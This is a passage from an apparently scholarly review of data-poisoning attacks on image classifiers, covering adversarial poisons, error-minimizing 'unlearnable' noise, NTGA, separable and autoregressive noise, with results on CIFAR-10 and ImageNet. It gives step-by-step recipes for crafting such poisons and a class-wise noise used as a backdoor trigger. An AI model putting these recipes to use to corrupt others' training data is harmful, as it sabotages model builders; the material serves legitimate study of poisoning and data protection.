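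This is a hypothesis, but it follows directly from the claim that the victim must learn the planted pattern as evidence for a label. It also accounts for an instability they report in an appendix, where some untargeted poisons turned out much weaker than others. PGD's random starting point affects which class an untargeted attack pushes an image into. The untargeted figures in the table come from one of their better poisoned datasets, so a poisoner who makes only one attempt might do worse than 6.25%. They recommend the class-targeted attack as more stable.

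The below-chance accuracy that reveals mislabelled features on CIFAR-10 doesn't appear on ImageNet. The victim model's 1.45% accuracy on ImageNet is useless in practice but still more than ten times the 0.1% expected from random guessing. With 1,000 classes, the model would have to misclassify more than 99.9% of images to fall below chance.

The poison also works across architectures. Untargeted poisons crafted on a ResNet-18 at 8/255 reduced the accuracy of all five victim architectures to between 6.11% and 10.98%. With each of four other crafting models, a ResNet-18 victim's accuracy was between 9.71% and 18.53%. We would expect this transfer if different networks learn similar non-robust features.

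Fowl and colleagues also tested poisoning on face recognition, where the poisoner protects only some of the people in the dataset. They perturbed the photographs of 50 people and left those of the other 10,525 unchanged. A network trained on the whole collection identified the 50 people in clean photographs 8% of the time, compared with 86% for a network trained without the poison.

### Twenty steps and 250 steps

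A few months before Fowl and colleagues' paper, *Unlearnable Examples* (2021) reported that adversarial examples don't work as poisons. Huang, Ma and colleagues ran 20 steps of PGD on each CIFAR-10 image against a trained ResNet-18, with the same budget of 8/255, but the victim still learned to classify clean images. The victim did badly only when all images of a class shared one adversarial perturbation.

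Huang and colleagues found this unsurprising. A perturbation shared by a whole class is an obvious clue to the label, but they argued that when each image has its own perturbation, there is no explicit correlation between perturbation and label for the network to learn. They also argued that high-loss images contribute more to training than low-loss ones, which would make error-maximizing noise the wrong choice for a poisoner.

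The results of Fowl and colleagues show that the first of these arguments fails. Two perturbed cat images can differ in every colour value and still both contain patterns typical of frogs. These patterns give the victim a consistent clue, but comparing the perturbations value by value would not reveal it.

The number of steps seems to be the main reason Huang and colleagues saw so little damage. When Fowl and colleagues reduced it from 250 to 100 and then to 50, the accuracy of a ResNet-18 victim rose from 6.25% to 9.87% and then to 16.53%. Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues, a group that includes several of the same researchers, went down to 10 steps using the class-targeted version of the same code in *Poisons that are learned faster are more effective* (2022). They also measured how often the poisoned images fooled four separately trained networks with different architectures.

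| PGD steps | Poisons that fool other networks (average) | Victim's final accuracy | Victim's highest accuracy during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 17.34% | 61.84% | 83.43% |
| 100 | 80.26% | 11.59% | 45.02% |
| 250 | 91.70% | 8.15% | 57.30% |

The crafting model also differed in this comparison: it was a ResNet-50 for 10 and 100 steps and a ResNet-18 for 250. This probably matters little, because when Fowl and colleagues switched from a ResNet-18 to a ResNet-50 at 250 steps, the change weakened their poison by only about 3.5 points.

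Ten steps are enough to fool the crafting model itself, which may be why 20 looked sufficient. In Nakkiran's experiments, ten steps at 8/255 fooled the target network 99.6% of the time, but a freshly trained network of the same kind only 52.1% of the time. PGD can therefore reach the wrong class well before the perturbation contains enough of that class for other networks to recognize it. Nakkiran's relabelling results for ten steps support this. By the renaming argument, they imply that a victim would classify 40.4% of clean images correctly and give the planted wrong answer for 23.7%, so at that strength it learns more from the visible image than from the planted pattern.

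So Huang and colleagues were probably right about the attack they ran but wrong to generalize from it to all error-maximizing noise. I doubt the number of steps explains the whole difference, because an accuracy of 61.84% after 10 steps and 16.53% after 50 suggests that 20 steps should already do noticeable damage. Their attack had no fixed target classes, so it may have been one of the weak untargeted poisons that Fowl and colleagues describe. Huang and colleagues also trained their victim models for 60 passes over the data, compared with 100 in the other two studies, and at a lower initial learning rate.

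The number of steps is also only a rough measure of how good the search is. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues tried MI-FGSM, a variant of PGD that carries momentum from one step to the next. Ten steps of MI-FGSM reduced the victim's accuracy to 25.27%, less than half its accuracy after ten steps of plain PGD.

Sandoval-Segura and colleagues found that the attacks that fool other networks most often are not always the best poisons. One attack shifts the colours of an image, warps it slightly and adds a small perturbation. Its images fooled the four other networks 91.13% of the time, about as often as those from 250-step PGD, but a victim trained on them still reached 80.00% accuracy. MI-FGSM with 250 steps fooled other networks only 38.12% of the time, yet it cut the victim's accuracy to 12.36%.

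Sandoval-Segura and colleagues conclude that stronger adversarial attacks do not necessarily make stronger poisons. This is consistent with the explanation by Fowl and colleagues, because fooling a network and teaching it are different tasks. An attack can fool a network by hiding the signs of a cat without adding consistent signs of anything else, which leaves the victim nothing misleading to learn. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues counted every misclassification as a success, so their measure doesn't separate such attacks from those that do add consistent signs of another class.

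But they also report that the model trained on the 250-step poison peaked at 57.30% accuracy on clean images, around the eighth pass over the data, before falling to 8.15%. It seems to learn a good deal about what the classes look like before it comes to rely on the planted patterns. A victim who had some clean images for validation could stop training at the peak.

Later tests of the class-targeted attack also found a weaker effect than the original. Liu and colleagues reran it in 2026, and the victim network reached 19.11% accuracy when trained with the usual random flips and crops, and 35.90% without them. Networks trained on clean data in the same two ways scored 91.45% and 83.93%. The attack still does severe damage in these tests, but whether it lowers accuracy to near 6% depends on how the poisons are crafted and how the victim is trained.

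### What relabelling does not prove

Networks trained on relabelled poisons reach 75.69% accuracy, nearly 19 points below the 94.56% reached by networks trained on clean images, and their error rate is more than four times as high. Fowl and colleagues therefore overstate the result in their preprint when they write that the relabelled poisons work almost as well as clean images. The abstract of the published version claims only that the relabelled images "remain effective for training", which is fair.

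The gap could have several causes. A cat relabelled "frog" still looks like a cat, so the visible content conflicts with the new label. The perturbation may also contain only some of the features a network uses to recognize frogs, or features of poorer quality. Relabelling shows that the perturbations contain useful class features, but because it mixes these effects, it does not show how much of the information in a natural image they hold.

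Even the rise to 75.69% may be partly due to the labels. In *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, Wallace (2019) trained a network on unaltered images that were all mislabeled, and it still generalized to the original test set. This can happen when the wrong labels carry information about the correct ones. A network mistakes cats for dogs more often than for trucks, so the wrong label "dog" suggests that the image might show a cat.

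This objection applies to the 75.69% because the relabelled poison was apparently the untargeted one. Fowl and colleagues list the 6.25% poison as untargeted, although Sandoval-Segura and colleagues describe it as targeted. In an untargeted attack, the wrong class depends on the individual image, so it can reveal something about what the image shows. A fixed rule for choosing the wrong class prevents this. The 43.7% of Ilyas and colleagues and the network that recognized cats from airplanes are therefore better evidence for planted features than the 75.69%, though Fowl and colleagues give no overall accuracy for the airplane experiment.

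Relabelling also can't show that the planted features are non-robust. In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) examined one of Ilyas and colleagues' relabelled datasets and found that faint robust cues could explain at least 23.5 percentage points of an 88% accuracy. The perturbations of Fowl and colleagues can be more than three times as large in ℓ2 norm as those of Ilyas and colleagues, which leaves more room for such cues. A poison that planted robust cues would still mislead its victim, but non-robust features would not fully explain why. The robust cues probably contribute little at this perturbation budget, since the poisons made with an adversarially trained crafting model did so little damage.

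## Error-minimizing noise and unlearnable examples

Huang and colleagues got weak results with adversarial examples, so they tried the opposite and perturbed each training image to lower its loss. They called the perturbation error-minimizing noise and the perturbed image an unlearnable example. Researchers later used the second term for most delusive perturbations. Li and colleagues describe this work as the first notable attempt at unlearnable data, although Feng and colleagues had proposed DeepConfuse for much the same purpose two years earlier.

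### The min-min problem

Huang and colleagues kept the outer minimization of adversarial training and turned its inner maximization into a second minimization:

min over θ of Σ min over ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, xᵢ + δᵢ, yᵢ).

The model and the noise are now both optimized to minimize the training loss. The poisoner keeps the noise and discards the model. On CIFAR-10, with a separate perturbation for each image and a budget of 8/255, the algorithm runs as follows.

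1. Start with a ResNet-18 that has random weights.
2. Train it for M = 10 steps on the images with their current perturbations.
3. For every image, run T = 20 PGD steps of size 0.8/255 that lower the model's loss on the true label instead of raising it.
4. Measure the model's error on the perturbed training set. If it is 1% or more, return to step 2 with the same model and perturbations.

M has to be small, presumably because a model that trained for long between rounds would learn to recognize the images by their natural content. Its loss would then already be low, leaving little for the noise to reduce. With M = 10 and batches of 128, the model trains on only 1,280 of the 50,000 images before the noise changes again, so it has little time to learn anything except the noise.

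The procedure doesn't require a model trained on clean data, and it takes about 60% as long as training a network normally. In *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) timed it at roughly 3,500 seconds for CIFAR-10 on one graphics card, compared with 4,100 for the adversarial poisons of Fowl and colleagues.

### What the noise does to the gradient

A linear classifier with two classes illustrates the effect. It multiplies each of an image's 3,072 colour values by a weight and sums the results to get a score s. The probability of the true class is p = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), and the loss is −log p. Suppose the weights average 0.052 in absolute value and one image has a score of 0, so each class has a probability of 0.5.

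The poisoner raises each colour value with a positive weight and lowers each one with a negative weight. One step of 0.8/255 adds 0.8/255 × 3,072 × 0.052, or about 0.5, to the score. The gradient of the loss with respect to the weights is −(1 − p) times the image, so the image's effect on the weights during training scales with 1 − p.

| Steps | Score | Probability of true class | Loss | 1 − p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
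| 0 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.693 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.731 | 0.313 | 0.269 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.881 | 0.127 | 0.119 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.993 | 0.007 | 0.007 |

After ten steps, every colour value has changed by the maximum of 8/255, and the other ten steps change nothing. The image's gradient with respect to the weights is now about 75 times smaller than before. Such images are called "unlearnable" because, if the noise brings the loss on every image close to zero, training has almost no gradient to follow, and the model behaves as if there were "nothing" to learn.

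However, the table describes the weights that the poisoner used to compute the noise, and a victim starts from different random weights. If these have the same size but unrelated signs, the effects of the changes to the 3,072 values mostly cancel out, and the noise typically shifts the victim's score by only about 0.09. The victim's loss stays near 0.69, and the gradient keeps nearly its full size.

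The linear example also suggests that such a victim would reduce its loss by learning the noise. The direction of the noise depends only on the poisoner's weights, so every image of one class receives the same noise and every image of the other class receives its negative. The natural content varies from image to image, while the noise pushes the victim's weights in the same direction at every step. Deep networks aren't linear, so the example is only a guide to what might happen in them.

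### One pattern per image or one per class

The algorithm above produces sample-wise noise, a separate perturbation for each image. Huang and colleagues also made class-wise noise, one perturbation shared by all images of a class. They built up each perturbation by taking one small step per image in the class, and stopped when the crafting model's error fell below 10%. This took only about 10% of normal training time, partly because they computed the noise from a fifth of the training images and then added it to all of them.

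The table gives the accuracy of a ResNet-18 on clean test images after training on the original images and on the perturbed ones.

| Dataset | Guessing | Sample-wise: original → perturbed | Class-wise: original → perturbed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10% | 94.77% → 19.93% | 94.95% → 16.42% |
| CIFAR-100 | 1% | 70.96% → 14.81% | 70.50% → 3.95% |
| ImageNet, 100 classes | 1% | 60.42% → 12.20% | 76.52% → 2.70% |

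CIFAR-100 is a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes. The two ImageNet results are not directly comparable because Huang and colleagues saved time in the sample-wise test by using only a fifth of the training images, which lowered accuracy on the original images. They also doubled the budget to 16/255 for ImageNet.

The noise works on networks other than the one that produced it. Sample-wise noise from a ResNet-18 left three other architectures with 18.89% to 29.00% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

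Class-wise noise is stronger on all three datasets, and it doesn't have to cover the whole image. A 16 × 16 pixel pattern, a quarter of a CIFAR-10 image, reduced accuracy to 19.19% even though Huang and colleagues placed it at a random position in each image. An 8 × 8 pattern was too small and left accuracy at 87.23%.

Noise is easier to expose when all the images in a class share one pattern. Yu and colleagues point out that a single leaked original breaks the protection, because anyone who has it can subtract it from the perturbed copy and then remove the noise from every image in the class. Giving each class two patterns and picking one at random for each image weakened the attack somewhat, to 25.41%.

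Class-wise noise can come from a different dataset. Huang and colleagues shrank ImageNet photographs to 32 × 32 pixels, computed noise for ImageNet classes, and added it to the CIFAR-10 classes that looked most similar. For example, they added the noise for Siamese cats to CIFAR-10 cats and the noise for zebras to horses. Three different networks trained on the resulting images each reached around 10% accuracy. This is useful for someone who wants to protect a few photographs but has no large collection to compute noise from.

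### Lowering the loss of a fixed model

A poisoner could skip the joint optimization and perturb images to lower the loss of an already trained model. Such perturbations first appeared as a way to make a bad model look good. Tao, Feng and colleagues (2020), in *With False Friends Like These, Who Can Notice Mistakes?*, considered someone who secretly perturbs the images used to evaluate a model. They called a perturbed image a hypocritical example if the model classifies it correctly but misclassifies the original. Perturbations with a budget of 8/255 raised the accuracy of a ResNet-18 trained on 90% wrong labels from 9.8% to 100%.

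Tao and colleagues used hypocritical perturbations as poisons in their 2021 paper on delusive attacks. They trained a standard model on clean data, froze its weights, and ran PGD to lower its loss on each training image. This attack left a ResNet-18 with 61.35% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 94.62% after training on clean data. The jointly optimized noise of Huang and colleagues left the same architecture with 19.93% at the same perturbation budget. The two groups trained their victim models differently, but that is unlikely to explain a gap of 41 points.

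The likely reason is that a trained model already recognizes cats by features that clean cats have, so lowering its loss strengthens those features. A victim model that learns the strengthened features relies on them too much, but they still indicate the right class in a clean photograph. Consistent with this, strengthening non-robust features does less harm than reversing them in the two-class model that Tao and colleagues analyse.

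The crafting model in the min-min problem starts with random weights, but perturbing its input images can still lower its loss. Tao and colleagues raised the accuracy of an untrained fully connected network from 8.56% to 99.56% by perturbing its test images. Such perturbations depend on the network's random weights and need not resemble anything in natural photographs. The min-min algorithm then trains the crafting model on images that contain these patterns. The model learns them, and the next round of noise makes them stronger. The final noise probably consists of patterns that a network can learn early in training and that clean images mostly lack.

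A fixed crafting model can still produce a strong poison if all images of a class share one perturbation. When Tao and colleagues tried this with the same loss-lowering objective, the victim's accuracy fell to 13.58%. Separate perturbations for each image can lower the crafting model's loss at least as far, since they could all be set to the shared one, but they reduced the victim's accuracy far less. The crafting model's loss is therefore a poor guide to the poison's strength, and the consistency of the pattern within a class seems to matter more.

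### Replacing the network with a kernel

In *Neural Tangent Generalization Attacks*, Yuan and Wu (2021) returned to the original bilevel goal of raising the victim's loss on clean images. Their attack, NTGA, replaces the victim with a stand-in model whose predictions after training are given by a formula, so the poisoner never has to train it.

The stand-in comes from the theory of very wide neural networks. As the supplement to *Neural Tangent Generalization Attacks* explains, the wider a network is, the better a first-order Taylor expansion around its initial parameters θ₀ describes it during training:

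f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀) · (θ − θ₀),

where ∇ is the gradient with respect to the parameters. This approximation is linear in θ, so with a squared-error loss its training has an exact solution. The images affect that solution only through the neural tangent kernel k(x, x′), the dot product of the gradients for two images, which measures how similar the network takes them to be. For infinitely wide networks, the kernel no longer depends on the particular random weights and stays constant throughout training.

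After training for a time t with learning rate η, the average prediction of such networks on clean validation images is

K_vn · K_nn⁻¹ · (I − e^(−η·K_nn·t)) · Y.

K_nn contains the kernel values for all pairs of training images, K_vn contains those between validation and training images, and Y contains the training labels. With a single training image x and a single validation image v, the formula shrinks to

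[k(v, x) / k(x, x)] · (1 − e^(−η·k(x, x)·t)) · y.

The prediction for v starts at 0 and moves towards the label y during training, scaled by how similar v is to x. Perturbing x changes both kernel values, and so changes the prediction for v. The poisoner can compute the gradient of the validation loss with respect to x directly and take signed steps that raise the loss; Yuan and Wu took ten.

The poisoner chooses the time t, which should match how long the victim is likely to train. NTGA reduced a ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 91.92% to 33.29% with t = 8, but only to 52.51% with t = 4,096 and to 81.45% when t was infinite. Small values of t produce smooth, simple patterns, which networks tend to learn early. Victims usually stop training long before the patterns produced by very large values of t would take effect.

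The formula requires the inverse of K_nn, which for CIFAR-10 would have about 1.8 billion entries. Yuan and Wu therefore split the training set into blocks of 4,000 images and optimized each block separately, which took about five hours. In a test with a fully connected surrogate, a ResNet-18's accuracy fell from 89.78% when they optimized each image alone to 80.34% with blocks of 100 and 39.68% with blocks of 4,000. As with hypocritical perturbations, the damage depends on whether the perturbations are coordinated across images.

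NTGA appears to be weaker than error-minimizing noise. Yu and colleagues list a ResNet-18 accuracy of 33.29% for NTGA and 19.93% for error-minimizing noise, but these match the originally published figures to the second decimal, so they may not be independent measurements. Hapuarachchi and Xiong (2026) ran new experiments in *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Current Status of Neural Tangent Generalization Attacks*, training a ResNet-50 pretrained on other images. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 55.32% after NTGA and 30.76% after error-minimizing noise.

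### Nothing to learn, or learning the noise

Huang and colleagues give two explanations of why their noise works. In the abstract, they attribute the effect to the low loss, which leaves the model with nothing to learn. But in the problem statement, they describe the goal as making the model learn a strong correlation between the noise and the labels. Later, they apply this second explanation only to class-wise noise and attribute the effect of sample-wise noise to the low loss.

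The explanations make different predictions about training accuracy. A victim that has nothing to learn should stay close to its random starting point and classify the perturbed training images poorly, unless the noise happens to suit its initial weights. One that learns the noise should classify those images almost perfectly.

Hapuarachchi and Xiong trained logistic regression, a linear classifier, on CIFAR-10 images with error-minimizing noise. It classified 99.98% of its training images correctly, compared with 48.04% when they trained it on clean images. A linear classifier is too simple to learn much about what cats and ships look like, so it must have predicted the labels from the noise. A deep network can fit anything that a linear classifier can, and the algorithm that crafts the noise runs until its ResNet-18 has an error below 1% on the perturbed images.

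Yu and colleagues fitted a linear classifier to the noise alone. It classified 100% of the sample-wise perturbations correctly, and did equally well on NTGA's perturbations. The same kind of classifier reached only 49.9% on the clean images, so it isn't flexible enough to fit any data. Huang and colleagues' claim that sample-wise perturbations have no explicit correlation with the label is therefore wrong for their own noise too.

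Huang and colleagues also tested whether class-wise noise could serve as a backdoor trigger, and their result supports the second explanation. They added the noise of a randomly chosen wrong class to clean test images. When at least 80% of the training images had carried the noise, the victim predicted that wrong class roughly three times out of four. A network that had ignored its training images should not respond to the noise this way.

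In another test, Huang and colleagues computed sample-wise noise for CIFAR-10's ships and added the perturbed ships to CIFAR-100 as an extra class. The victim model's accuracy on clean ships rose to about 60% early in training, but by the end the model could no longer recognize them. If the noise had only removed the gradient, the model would never have learned about ships. It seems to have learned what ships look like and then switched to relying on the noise.

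Random patterns are further evidence against the first explanation, because they aren't optimized to lower any loss but do similar damage when all the images in a class share one. Adversarial training restores most of the lost accuracy, but this is consistent with both explanations, because it raises the loss on the perturbed images again, which gives the network something to learn, and also makes faint patterns unreliable.

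The low loss probably still plays a part, but only after the victim has learned the noise, which it learns first because the noise is simple and always agrees with the label. On this view, learning the noise brings the victim's loss on the training images close to zero, and the remaining gradient is too small for it to learn much about their natural content. In the linear example, an image that the classifier gets right with a probability of 0.993 has almost no further influence on the weights.

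Neither explanation fully accounts for the accuracy that remains. Networks trained on images with sample-wise noise still classify 14.81% of clean CIFAR-100 images correctly, while a network that had learned nothing, or only patterns that never occur in clean photographs, would score about 1%. Either these networks learn some natural content before or alongside the noise, or the noise itself contains some of the features found in clean photographs of the class. Class-wise noise leaves much lower accuracy, 3.95%, perhaps because a pattern that has to fit every image of a class is easier for the network to learn than the content of the photographs.

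## Are the planted signals non-robust features or arbitrary shortcuts?

Researchers give two explanations of what a victim model learns from a delusive perturbation, and they often merge them. In one, the perturbation contains features that also predict classes in clean images, such as the frog patterns that Fowl and colleagues added to images labeled "cat". In the other, the perturbation can be any pattern that is easy to learn and always appears with the same label, even one that never occurs in a natural photograph.

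Planted non-robust features and arbitrary patterns are both shortcuts. Adding a frog pattern to training images labeled "cat" makes the victim model classify clean frogs as cats at test time, because clean frogs also contain that pattern. An arbitrary pattern doesn't cause this error because clean images don't contain it.

The definition of a non-robust feature fits both explanations, because usefulness is an average over some data distribution. If every cat in a poisoned training set has the same random speckle, the speckle predicts "cat" very well in that set. A perturbation of at most twice the poisoner's budget can replace it with another class's speckle, so it is a non-robust feature of the poisoned data, although it predicts nothing in clean photographs. The disagreement is about whether the planted signals are also features of the clean data.

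### How to tell them apart

The most direct test is to relabel each poisoned image with the class whose pattern it contains, then train a network on the relabelled images. If the network scores well above chance on clean images, the pattern for each class probably also occurs in clean images of that class. Relabelling can't make an arbitrary pattern useful, because the pattern belongs to no natural class. Networks trained on the relabelled poisons of Fowl and colleagues did score well above chance on clean images, though the labels themselves probably helped.

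Clean accuracy far below chance also points to misleading features of the clean data, but only if the poisoner has perturbed every class. Yu and colleagues added patterns, generated without using any images, to a single class of CIFAR-10. The victim model correctly classified 94.7% of clean images from the other nine classes, but only 2.7% from the perturbed class. It had presumably learned to assign images without such a pattern to the other classes.

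Knowing where the pattern came from also helps distinguish non-robust features from arbitrary shortcuts. If a poisoner can generate the pattern before seeing the dataset, it can resemble a feature of the clean data only by coincidence.

### One random pattern per class

The simplest arbitrary pattern is random noise that all images of a class share. Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues (2023), in *What Can We Learn from Unlearnable Datasets?*, raised or lowered each colour value by 8/255 according to a coin flip, with one set of flips per class. A ResNet-18 trained on the result classified 10.03% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly. Because the noise was random, non-robust features of clean photographs can't explain this damage.

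Random patterns are less dependable than this figure suggests. A year earlier, *Autoregressive Perturbations for Data Poisoning* (Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues, 2022), from the same group, tested weaker ones, with an ℓ2 norm of 1 instead of about 1.7. These reduced a ResNet-18's accuracy to 18.45% on CIFAR-10 but barely affected it on CIFAR-100, where it was 73.90% compared with 75.30% after clean training. The stronger patterns of 2023 reduced CIFAR-100 accuracy to 1.30%. At a norm of 0.5, random patterns did no damage even on CIFAR-10.

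The victim's architecture also matters. With the same patterns of norm 1, a DenseNet reached 9.96% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a MobileNet 46.61% and an EfficientNet 86.89%, although all three are convolutional networks.

Huang and colleagues also found that a victim can limit the damage from class-wise random noise by stopping training early. This is consistent with the 2023 experiments, in which clean accuracy peaked early and then fell to chance.

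### Linear separability

A linear classifier has a list of weights w_c and a constant b_c for each class c. It assigns a perturbation δ to the class with the highest score w_c·δ + b_c. A set of labelled perturbations is linearly separable if some choice of weights and constants classifies all of them correctly.

Random class-wise patterns are easy to separate, even when natural images surround them. Take the pattern v_c of each class as that class's weights, with no training at all. Adding v_y to an image of class y raises the score for y by

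v_y·v_y = 3,072 × (8/255)² ≈ 3.0.

The planted signal typically changes each of the other nine scores by only about 0.05, because products of unrelated signs nearly cancel. The photograph also contributes to every score, typically about 0.9 for a uniform mid-grey image. Zhu, Yu and Gao tested this classifier on CIFAR-10 in *Detection and Defense of Unlearnable Examples* (2024). It correctly classified 49,963 of the 50,000 perturbed training images.

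They also proved that, for N images with d colour values each and C classes, the perturbed images are linearly separable with probability at least

1 − NC·(2e^(−dε²/18) + e^(−d/32)).

For CIFAR-10 at 8/255, this expression is far below zero, so the theorem guarantees nothing and the experiment is much better evidence. With the same number of images and classes, each image would need about 250,000 colour values for the guarantee to apply.

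Perturbations generated individually for each image are usually linearly separable, although they could be much harder to separate. Yu and colleagues' linear classifiers perfectly fitted the perturbations from error-minimizing noise, NTGA, DeepConfuse and class-targeted adversarial poisons, and fitted those from untargeted adversarial poisons with 91.5% accuracy. Nobody had designed these attacks to produce linearly separable perturbations.

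Yu and colleagues then reversed the procedure and built separable noise directly, without a network or any photographs:

1. Cover the image with a grid of 8 × 8 pixel squares.
2. Give each class its own corner of a hypercube that has one dimension per square.
3. For each image, draw a random point near the corner of its class.
4. Fill each square with the value of the corresponding coordinate.
5. Crop the result to the size of the image, scale it down to an ℓ2 norm of about 1.3, and add it.

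This took less than three seconds on an ordinary processor. A ResNet-18's accuracy fell from 94.69% to 13.54% on CIFAR-10, and from 79.7% to 11.0% on 100 classes of ImageNet. In 2023, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues found a weaker but still severe effect on CIFAR-10, with an accuracy of 25.75%.

Yu and colleagues conclude that linear separability is sufficient for a successful attack, but one of their own experiments contradicts this. When they drew a separate number for every pixel instead of every square, the victim's clean accuracy stayed high, even though they generated the separable points by the same method. They trained with random crops and flips, which may disturb fine noise more than large uniform squares. A pattern therefore has to be easy to learn under the victim's own training procedure, and a linear fit to the raw perturbations doesn't measure that.

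### Noise made with a linear classifier

Perturbation-Induced Linearization, the method of Liu and colleagues, uses a linear classifier to make the noise. The poisoner trains the classifier f on clean images, freezes it, and looks for the δ within the budget that minimizes

λ·CE( f(δ), y ) + (1 − λ)·KL( f(x − δ), uniform ),

with λ = 0.9. The released image is x − δ. CE is the cross-entropy loss, so the left-hand term makes δ on its own look like class y to the classifier. KL measures the distance between two probability distributions, so the right-hand term makes the released image look equally like every class.

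Crafting effective perturbations does not require a deep model. At 8/255, a ResNet-18's accuracy fell from 92.11% to 12.77%, and four other convolutional architectures scored between 14.05% and 20.32%. Perturbing CIFAR-10 took about 41 seconds, compared with about 11 hours for the class-targeted poisons of Fowl and colleagues in the same timing test.

Liu and colleagues also checked that the victim model had learned the noise. They added perturbations from random training images to clean test images. In 96.36% of cases, the model predicted the label that went with the perturbation, regardless of what the test image showed.

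This noise is simple but not arbitrary, because its directions come from a classifier trained on clean photographs, and such classifiers label about half of CIFAR-10 correctly. Because the poisoner subtracts δ, a released cat image contains less linear evidence for "cat" than the original. The victim learns this reversed evidence as a sign of a cat, but the evidence in clean cat images isn't reversed. We might therefore expect accuracy below 10%, but none of the five networks fell that far. Perhaps the linear evidence in natural photographs is too weak or inconsistent to trigger what the victim has learned.

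### Autoregressive noise

The clearest counterexample to linear separability is autoregressive noise, which Sandoval-Segura and colleagues introduced in 2022. In autoregressive noise, each value is a fixed weighted sum of earlier values. A one-dimensional example is

xₜ = 0.5·xₜ₋₁ + 0.5·xₜ₋₂.

Starting values of 4 and 8 give 6, 7 and 6.5, and starting values of −2 and 2 give 0, 1 and 0.5. A filter with the weights (0.5, 0.5, −1) gives zero on any three neighbouring values in either sequence, even though the two sequences look unrelated.

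In the image version, the last value in each sliding 3 × 3 window is a weighted sum of the other eight. Each class has three sets of weights, one per colour channel. For every image, the poisoner fills the first two rows and columns with new random numbers, computes the rest of the noise from them, cuts off the edges, and scales the result to an ℓ2 norm of 1. The noise therefore differs between images in a class but follows the same rule.

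Sandoval-Segura and colleagues set every parameter of a three-layer convolutional network by hand to show that this noise is simple for such a network. The network slides one filter per class over the noise, keeps each filter's largest positive response, and picks the class whose response is smallest, because the matching filter gives zero everywhere. It classified 5,000 noise samples from each of ten classes perfectly without any training.

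A linear classifier can't do this. The random starting values are as likely to be negative as positive, so any noise pattern and its negative are equally likely to appear under the same label. Weights that give one a high score tend to give the other a low one. When Sandoval-Segura and colleagues fitted a linear classifier to the noise in 2023, its accuracy was only 39.58% on the data it was fitted to, compared with 53.88% on clean images.

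The noise is still a strong poison. A ResNet-18 trained on it scored 11.75% on clean CIFAR-10 images, compared with 93.62% after clean training. The damage varied little with the victim's optimizer and learning-rate schedule. Across nine combinations, accuracy averaged 12.23% with a standard deviation of 1.22 points, compared with 33.39% and 31.24 points for class-wise random noise. Even a vision transformer, which doesn't rely on sliding filters the way a ResNet does, fell to 19.66%.

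So an attack can work without linear separability. But autoregressive noise is strong evidence that arbitrary patterns are enough. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues used the same ten sets of rules on CIFAR-10, SVHN (house numbers) and STL-10 (larger photographs). A ResNet-18 trained on the poisoned data reached 6.77% test accuracy on SVHN and 11.65% on STL-10. Since the same rules work on photographs of animals and on house numbers, they don't describe features of either.

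The result also counts against Liu and colleagues' view that poisons work by making deep networks more linear. In their own test, with half of the training images perturbed, autoregressive noise increased the accuracy lost to weak FGSM by 25.15 points, compared with 16.40 for their linear noise. Susceptibility to FGSM evidently doesn't correspond to how linear the planted pattern is.

### What victims learn besides the noise

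A network can have useful internal features and still give wrong answers if its last layer maps those features to the wrong labels. To test for this, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues (2023) saved a ResNet-18 after every pass over the poisoned data, froze all but the last layer of each saved copy, and fitted a new last layer using 5,000 clean images. The same procedure on a network with random weights gave 35.97% accuracy, so only higher accuracy suggests that the network learned something useful from the poisoned data.

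The table gives their CIFAR-10 results. The two middle columns show how well a linear classifier fitted its training data when trained on the perturbations alone and when trained on the perturbed images.

| Training data | Victim's clean accuracy | Linear fit, perturbations alone | Linear fit, perturbed images | Best accuracy with a new last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class-targeted adversarial poison | 7.96% | 100% | 62.40% | 69.99% |
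| NTGA | 40.78% | 100% | 31.48% | 57.12% |
| Sample-wise error-minimizing noise | 24.56% | 100% | 100% | 39.56% |
| Synthetic separable noise | 25.75% | 100% | 100% | 43.31% |
| Class-wise random noise | 10.03% | 100% | 100% | 66.79% |
| Autoregressive noise | 13.77% | 39.58% | 53.97% | 58.73% |

The last column alone doesn't separate features of clean data from arbitrary patterns, since random noise scores almost as high as the adversarial poison. How the features changed during training is more informative. With the adversarial poison, they kept improving throughout training while the victim's own accuracy fell below chance, and at the end a new last layer still reached nearly 70%. We would expect this if the victim was learning to detect frogs but label them as cats. With random and autoregressive noise, useful features appeared only in the first few passes, and further training destroyed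 them. Those features must have come from the photographs, because the noise contains none.

Error-minimizing noise left the fewest useful features in the trained networks. With the class-wise version, the best accuracy after training a new last layer was 34.09%, slightly worse than with random weights. If this noise contained many features of clean images, the network should have retained some of them. The results for autoregressive noise depend on the architecture. A vision transformer scored 23.13 points higher than with random weights, but a GoogLeNet scored 7.96 points lower. The adversarial poison left useful features in all four architectures tested.

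Sandoval-Segura and colleagues see a privacy problem in these results, because a network trained on a supposedly protected dataset still learns something about its images. That is fair, but a thief who has the 5,000 clean images this procedure uses would do better to train on those alone than to fit a new last layer to the features of a network trained on the poisoned data. In the group's 2022 experiments, a ResNet-18 trained from scratch on that many clean CIFAR-10 images, a tenth of the training set, reached 81.01% accuracy.

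### The mutual-information account

Zhu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work*, propose one explanation for all of these attacks. Mutual information measures how much knowing one random quantity tells us about another:

I(A, B) = E[ log( p(a, b) / (p(a)·p(b)) ) ].

Zhu, Miao and colleagues argue that poisons work by reducing the mutual information between the features a network computes from a clean image, just before its last layer, and those it computes from the poisoned version of that image. Mutual information is zero when the two sets of features are independent.

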